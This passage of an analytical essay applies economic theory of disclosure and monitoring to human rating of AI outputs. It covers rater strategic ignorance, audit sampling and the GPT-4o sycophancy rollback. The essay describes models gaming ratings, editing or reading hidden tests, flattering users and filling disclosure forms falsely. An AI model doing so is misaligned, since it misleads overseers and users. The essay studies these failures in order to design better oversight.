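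A critic may do better if it supplies evidence without a verdict. Researchers call this evaluative AI: the system lists the evidence for and against each possible answer, and the person decides. In an experiment on judging house prices, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that participants used the evidence more often under this design than when they got a recommendation, or an explanation alone. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) points out that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer to be told the answer. The design suits a rater with time and curiosity, but for one with three minutes per task, it brings back the effort that the critic was supposed to remove.

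Two critics could also argue opposite sides. UK AISI asks whether people can tell which of two copies of a strong model is right when one attacks the other's argument. It notes that in earlier trials with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments so tangled that nobody could find the flaw. Raters who lack the skill to judge an answer may also be unable to judge a debate about it.

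### Matching the design to the cause

A principal usually doesn't know why its raters leave evidence unopened, and the designs address different causes. Where the table lists a design as addressing a preference for not knowing, that claim is based on dictator games or on reasoning about incentives.

| Design | Looking costs too much | The rater lacks skill | The rater prefers not to know |
|---|---|---|---|
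| Bonus for agreeing with an expert | Helps if the expert opens the evidence | Identifies weak raters, doesn't help them | Helps if the expert opens the evidence |
| Bonus for self-consistency | Catches random answers only | No | No |
| Golden questions with planted faults | Yes, if the bonus covers the looks | Identifies weak raters, doesn't help them | Partly, by putting a price on ignorance |
| Peer prediction | Only if most others already look | No | Only if most others already look |
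| Forced choice between looking and not looking | Only careless skipping | No | Partly, by weakening the excuse |
| Compulsory display | Yes, if the evidence is short | No | Yes, though she can still ignore it |
| Paying for the time a rejection takes | No | No | Yes, if she is avoiding the extra work |
| Separate searcher, paid per confirmed fault | Yes, by paying someone else to look | Yes, if the searcher is more skilled | Yes, if the rater has to see the report |
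| AI critic | Yes, where it raises a warning | Partly, at the risk of over-reliance | Partly, because false alarms offer an excuse |

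## Does the organisation that commissions the ratings want to know?

An organisation that commissions ratings can also avoid evidence, by not recording whether raters opened the sources and test results, or by skipping a test that might delay a launch. Economists have found cases in which an employer does better by knowing less, but those cases mostly don't fit raters or models in training. There is little evidence of what these organisations actually do. The most useful evidence is OpenAI's account of a release it withdrew in April 2025, an episode that looks more like misjudgment than avoidance.

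### One pool or two

A naive principal takes approvals at face value. A sophisticated principal foresees that raters may not open the evidence and that training will teach the model to exploit this, so for each rating it records whether the rater opened the evidence.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 outputs and open the evidence for half of them. The model has gamed 5% of the outputs they check this way and 15% of the rest, perhaps because raters avoid answers that look suspicious or tedious to check. Raters catch 80% of the gamed outputs when they open the evidence, and they approve every output unless they find a fault in it.

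| | Outputs | Gamed | Caught | Approved | Gamed share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence opened | 500 | 25 | 20 | 480 | 1% |
| Evidence not opened | 500 | 75 | 0 | 500 | 15% |
| Together | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 980 | 8% |

The naive principal has one pool of 980 approvals, 8% of them gamed, and trains on all of them as if they were equally good. The sophisticated principal has two pools and can treat them differently. If it can inspect only 100 approvals, it will find about 12 gamed ones by taking them all from the unopened pool, but only about six by choosing at random.

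The organisation could also discard the ratings where the rater didn't open the source and train on the other 480. But raters probably open short sources more readily than long ones, so the model would get hardly any feedback on answers that rely on long sources.

Keeping a log isn't enough to find the true rate of gaming. The principal also has to open some of the unopened evidence itself. If it knows that half the evidence stayed closed but assumes that gaming was equally common in both halves, it would expect 5% in the unopened pool and 3% overall. A sample of 100 from that pool would probably turn up between 6 and 18 cases, which puts the rate somewhere between 7% and 23%. That estimate is rough, but it rules out 5%.

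The difference between the two principals grows with training. If the next version of the model games 30% of the outputs that raters leave unopened, and everything else stays the same, gamed outputs rise to 16% of all approvals. Raters still approve 98% of outputs, so a principal that watches only the approval rate sees no change.

### When silence is bad news

A principal may not have to search for evidence if it can get others to volunteer it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who knows several facts about his product and earns more when the buyer purchases more. He can withhold any fact but can't misreport one. Milgrom proved that if the buyer is rational and can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase.

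Suppose a program's score on the hidden tests is 100, 80, 60, 40 or 20, each equally likely. A rater knows the score, wants the principal to think well of the program she approved, and can attach the result or leave it out. If raters never attached results, the principal would value every program at the average, 60. A rater whose program scored 80 or 100 would then gain by attaching the result. The unreported scores would then be 60, 40 and 20, which average 40, so the rater with a 60 attaches hers too. That lowers the average to 30, so the rater with a 40 attaches hers as well. Only a score of 20 goes unreported, so the principal can infer that a program with no result attached scored 20.

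Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer's estimate below the truth. A rational buyer's estimates can't be too high on average either, so they must always be exactly right.

In another possible outcome, the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman makes only uninformative ones. Milgrom sets this aside because a buyer wouldn't ignore precise information relevant to the purchase. But the outcome describes a basic RLHF dataset fairly well, because if the principal stores only which answer the rater picked, the rater gains nothing by attaching evidence.

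He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. A principal with time to read only three of an answer's 20 citations should assume the same if the model chose which three to show. A principal that picks the three itself can be less suspicious.

### Innocent silence and empty clicks

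Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to detect withholding. He calls this an extreme assumption because the buyer must be able to verify even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows.

Silence is less damaging to a seller who may have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether he is hiding a bad result or has no findings.

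In the hidden-test example, suppose half of all raters have no result for an innocent reason, such as a crashed server. Raters with scores of 100, 80 or 60 still attach them, while those with 40 or 20 stay silent. The programs with no attached result now have an average true score of 51 instead of 20. A rater who hides a score of 20 therefore raises the principal's estimate by 31 points, and can blame the server for the missing result.

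A strategically ignorant rater has no result to hide, so the principal can only draw conclusions from her decision not to look. Not looking is a bad sign if she did it out of suspicion, as in the table above, where gaming was three times as common among the unopened outputs. It might be a good sign if she skips only the sources she knows to be reliable. The principal can't tell which applies by reasoning alone, so it again needs a sample of unopened evidence. Distrusting every output for which she reports no evidence would also encourage the padding that Lang and colleagues' theory predicts.

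Raters can open evidence without reading it. Suppose the principal announces that it will pay only for ratings whose evidence the rater opened. Opening a page takes a second and reading it takes a minute, so some raters will click and move on. If everyone who used to leave the evidence closed now does this, the log will record 1,000 opened outputs, but 8% of the approvals will still be gamed. The principal is then worse off in one respect than a naive one, because it thinks it has solved the problem.

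Recording how long the page stays open helps only a little, since a rater can leave it open while she does something else. Asking her to copy the sentence that supports the claim is better, because she has to find it first. Planting faults is better still, because it tests whether she notices a problem.

The model can also be in the position of Milgrom's salesman, since it chooses what evidence to show the rater. UK AISI lists the disclosure of verifiable information among its open questions for alignment research, and asks whether restricting the form of a message could make an AI with different goals reveal more. A fixed form would address Milgrom's main condition, because if every coding answer had to state how many tests the model ran and how many failed, a blank would be obvious. UK AISI also points out that training can change the sender's goals, unlike in most economic models. Milgrom's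 salesman always wants to sell more, whereas a model that loses reward for each blank may acquire a lasting habit of filling in the form. If the principal never checks the entries, the model may equally learn to fill it in falsely.

### Reasons to know less

The standard result in economics, from Holmstrom (1979), is that any additional information about what an agent did, however imperfect, can be used to make both the principal and the agent better off. Later work found exceptions, many of which concern promises the principal can't keep. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) showed that cheaper information about an agent's performance can weaken her incentives by making the principal's threats less believable.

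For example, suppose an agency threatens to replace any rater who fails its annual review. Three-quarters of its raters are able. An able rater fails 10% of the time if she tries and 50% of the time if she doesn't, while a less able rater fails 50% of the time either way.

- If the agency sees only the failure, it concludes that the rater is able with a probability of 37.5%. A new recruit is able with a probability of 75%, so the agency really will replace her. Keeping the job is worth $100 to her, and trying cuts her risk of losing it by 40 percentage points, so trying is worth $40.
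- If the agency can also find out cheaply why she failed, it will learn that an able rater just had bad luck or a lazy week. It will keep her, because she is a better bet than a stranger. She knows this in advance, so trying is worth nothing to her.

The agency with better information is better at recognising able raters, but it gets less effort from them.

This could apply to scarce experts. A principal with only a handful of cardiologists will probably forgive one who missed a planted fault if the log shows that she had been reading difficult cases all day. It is less likely to matter for most raters. Workers' accounts suggest that platforms replace people quickly and don't always explain why, and it is hard to appeal to circumstances when software applies a rule automatically. The log also mainly records what a rater did, which is the kind of information that is useful to a principal under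 Holmstrom's result.

Crémer's argument hardly applies to a model in training, because the training software applies a low score without relenting. The developer's staff can relent, however. If they read the logs and excuse each case of gaming as a harmless quirk of the test, the model keeps the reward, and training continues to encourage gaming. A fixed rule that any detected gaming scores zero would prevent this, though some of the zeros would be unfair.

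The kind of information also matters. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat distinguishes between observing an expert's action and observing its consequences. An expert whose actions are observed has a reason to ignore what she privately knows and do what people expect of a competent expert. Similarly, if the organisation sees a rater's verdicts, she might approve an answer because most raters would, even though she has noticed something odd in it. Recording whether her verdict turned out to be right carries less of this risk.

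Exact records can also help people do the minimum. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, found that shirking may increase with the principal's information if pay drops sharply beyond a certain level of observed shirking. Suppose a rater has to open the evidence for 60% of outputs. If the principal samples 20 of her ratings and requires that she opened the evidence for at least 12, she fails 40% of the time by opening 60% and only 1% of the time by opening 80%, so she has good reason to open 80%. If the principal logs every rating, she can open exactly 60% with no risk of failing.

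### Checking and initiative

Close checking can also discourage a subordinate from finding things out. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who hasn't studied a matter will usually accept an informed subordinate's proposal, which gives the subordinate real authority. But if the principal studies the matter too, the principal can overrule her.

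In their model, the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal with probability e, the principal learns enough to decide for itself with probability E, and the subordinate gains b if she gets her way. She puts in effort until

(1 − E)·b = the cost of a little more effort

The more the principal investigates, the less often her own work counts, and the less of it she does.

Suppose a tester looks for weaknesses in a model and recommends which one to fix first. Having her preferred fix chosen is worth $8 to her, and the effort needed to succeed with probability e costs her 5e² dollars. Her best choice of e is then 0.8·(1 − E). The fix she prefers is worth $90,000 to the principal, while the fix the principal would choose if fully informed is worth $100,000.

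| | Principal leaves it to her | Principal investigates, succeeding half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she finds something | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that at least one of them does | 80% | 70% |
| Average value to the principal | $72,000 | $68,000 |

The principal loses by investigating even if its own investigation is free.

This is a good reason not to routinely redo an expert tester's work, but a weak one for leaving ordinary raters unchecked. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from cases such as tax evasion or embezzlement, where everybody knows beforehand what counts as wrongdoing and more checking makes people behave better. Approving an answer without opening the source is closer to that kind of misconduct than to a failure of initiative. A rater on a flat fee also gains little from getting her way, so she has little initiative to lose.

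The same distinction applies to a model in training. More frequent checks for known kinds of wrongdoing, such as reading a hidden test suite or editing the test files, should reduce them. Checking every step of the model's method against an approved list could be harmful, because training would favour conventional solutions over better ones. That wouldn't discourage the model in Aghion and Tirole's sense, since they assume a subordinate who expects to be overruled.

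None of these results gives a principal a good reason not to record whether raters open the evidence, but they do suggest some caution about what it does with the records. Crémer's later paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009), showed that restricting information flow between a principal and an agent can strengthen the agent's incentives to reveal what she privately knows. A principal might therefore show the logs to the people who clean the training data but not to those who decide raters' contracts. A rater who opened a failed test and still approved the answer would then have less to fear from the record.

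### When the principal has something to lose

Like a rater, the organisation may also prefer ignorance because knowing would oblige it to do something it would rather avoid. It might have to delay a launch, release a model that users like less, or create a written record that a court could later read.

Suppose a developer could run a free test before a launch. There is a 10% chance that the model seriously games its ratings, and the test would reveal this 80% of the time. Delaying the launch to fix the problem costs $20 million. Launching without fixing it causes $50 million of harm, of which the developer bears $10 million and users bear the rest. If the developer launches knowing about the problem, it also loses K through penalties and damage to its reputation.

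From everyone's point of view together, the developer should run the test, since a $20 million delay would prevent $50 million of harm. But the developer compares the delay with its own $10 million. If it finds the problem, it either delays, which costs $10 million more than launching in ignorance, or launches anyway and pays K. Its expected loss from testing is

0.08 × min($10 million, K)

With K at $15 million, that comes to $800,000. The formula is the same as the rater's. If the developer bore all $50 million of the harm, it would gain $2.4 million on average by testing.

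A developer's motive to find out therefore depends on how much of the harm it suffers itself, and how soon. If its model cheats crudely and breaks customers' software, the developer may lose those customers within weeks. It has less to lose when an answer pleases users but misleads them, because the same users supply the approval figures it watches.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

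The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

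Before the release, OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had talked to it said it felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

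The company considered holding the update back on the testers' word alone, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. It now says that decision was wrong. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers.

User approval deserved very little weight here, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose the testers' unease put the chance of a real problem at 40%. A principal that expects users to like a sound update 80% of the time and a sycophantic one 90% of the time would raise that estimate slightly, to 43%, after a successful trial. A principal that agrees about sound updates but expects users to like a sycophantic one only 20% of the time would lower it to 14% and launch with confidence. They draw different conclusions from the same data because only the first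 considered whether gaming could have produced it.

OpenAI's account mostly suggests misjudgment rather than strategic ignorance. The company asked for the testers' opinions, discussed them, and gave them too little weight. It reversed the release within days and published this unflattering account. The account doesn't show anyone declining a test for fear of the result.

OpenAI may still have avoided the question. It knew of the risk and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made any of that research part of the release process. After the testers' comments, it could have paused for a day and asked the model some questions designed to invite flattery. OpenAI describes a choice between launching and withholding, and doesn't say whether anyone proposed such a test. It would be strategic ignorance if someone did and a manager refused because of the launch date,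 but an oversight if nobody thought of it. The only account is OpenAI's own, and a company that had avoided the question would have little reason to publish that.

OpenAI's promised changes address both explanations. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user metrics look good. It also planned to give testers' hands-on judgment more weight, add an optional early trial for volunteers, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. Previously, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches directly.

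A promise to block a launch on a tester's hunch is hard for outsiders to verify, because hunches leave little evidence. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the testers had neither formal nor real authority over this release. Testers who expect management to overrule them have less reason to look hard for problems next time, so the promise could matter even if OpenAI never has to block a launch.

### When the law counts ignorance as knowledge

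Many offences require that the defendant knew something, which seems to reward people who avoid finding out. Courts partly addressed this long ago by treating wilful ignorance like knowledge. In *R. v. Sleep*, an English case about the possession of naval stores, the judge said the jury could convict only if the defendant knew the goods belonged to the government or had wilfully shut his eyes to that fact. In *United States v. Jewell*, an American court held that proof of wilful ignorance satisfied the knowledge requirement for possessing and importing drugs.

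*In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* is closer to the position of a company that designs its systems to keep itself ignorant. The operators of a file-sharing service, accused of contributing to copyright infringement, argued that their technology gave them no way to see what users were exchanging. The court treated this as wilful blindness and rejected the defence. A principal that deliberately built its rating page so that nobody could tell which evidence raters had opened might not succeed with a similar argument.

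If the law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, the developer in the launch example has to pay K whether it looks or not. Its position then changes:

- If it doesn't test, it launches in ignorance and faces $25 million in costs whenever the test would have found the problem, or $2 million on average.
- If it tests, it delays the launch in those cases at a cost of $20 million, or $1.6 million on average.

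Testing now saves it $400,000, whereas before it cost $800,000.

The doctrine probably wouldn't apply to that developer, though. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, which has applied it to money laundering, requires that the defendant was aware of a high probability of crime, was indifferent to it, and deliberately stayed ignorant when they could have found out. A 10% chance of gaming is not a high probability, and a tester's feeling that something is slightly off doesn't establish one. The doctrine also applies only under a law where knowledge matters. Training a model on poor ratings isn't a crime, so the doctrine would become relevant only if the developer did something like make a false statement about the model's safety or break a duty to report known faults.

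A careless principal is a different case. The Brazilian criminal lawyer Pierpaolo Cruz Bottini objects that the doctrine can punish negligence as if it were intent, which he thinks is inappropriate where the law doesn't punish negligent money laundering. A court would face the same difficulty with a developer that never tested for sycophancy, because the missing test wouldn't show whether the developer suspected a problem and chose not to check or had other priorities.

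### Who pays the examiner?

An outside examiner can investigate on the principal's behalf and has no launch of its own at stake. It could open a random sample of the evidence that raters left closed, run tests the developer hasn't seen, and read the logs behind a few hundred approvals. In the first example, checking 100 items whose evidence was left unopened would be enough to show that approvals of such items were much less reliable than the rest.

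Suppose a developer chooses and pays its own examiner, the contract brings the examiner $500,000 in profit a year, and a serious finding raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. Each serious finding then costs the examiner $200,000 in expected profit, so the examiner has a reason not to look too closely either. A fixed term of several years would postpone that loss. It would largely disappear if all developers paid into a common fund and an independent body chose the examiner.

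Paying examiners for each fault they find would create the opposite problem, since they could profit from reporting trivial faults. An examiner of a well-behaved model will mostly find nothing and, like the auditors in the experiments, may get less credit for that result. Its fee should therefore depend on the work it did, not on what it found.

Control over publication matters as much as the fee. OpenAI had that control over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer can suppress a bad report, the public can rely on Milgrom's argument only when it knows an examination took place. Otherwise, a developer that suppressed its report looks the same as one that never had an examination. Announcing each examination in advance, with its scope and the date results are due, would make a missing report easy to notice.

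The examiner also needs to choose what it examines. A developer that selects the logs can hand over its best ones, as Milgrom's salesman does when a buyer has time for only a few facts. An examiner working inside the company could draw its own samples and would notice sooner if a kind of evidence was missing. But it would also depend on the goodwill of the people it examines for everyday help, which may make it reluctant to press them.

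Even a well-informed examiner may have no power over the decision to release a model. OpenAI's testers gave their opinion before the GPT-4o launch, and the company went ahead anyway. Letting examiners block a release would prevent that, but an overcautious examiner could then hold up sound models without bearing the losses. A less drastic rule would let the developer overrule the examiner only in writing, recording both the objection and its own reasons, so that it couldn't later claim it hadn't known.
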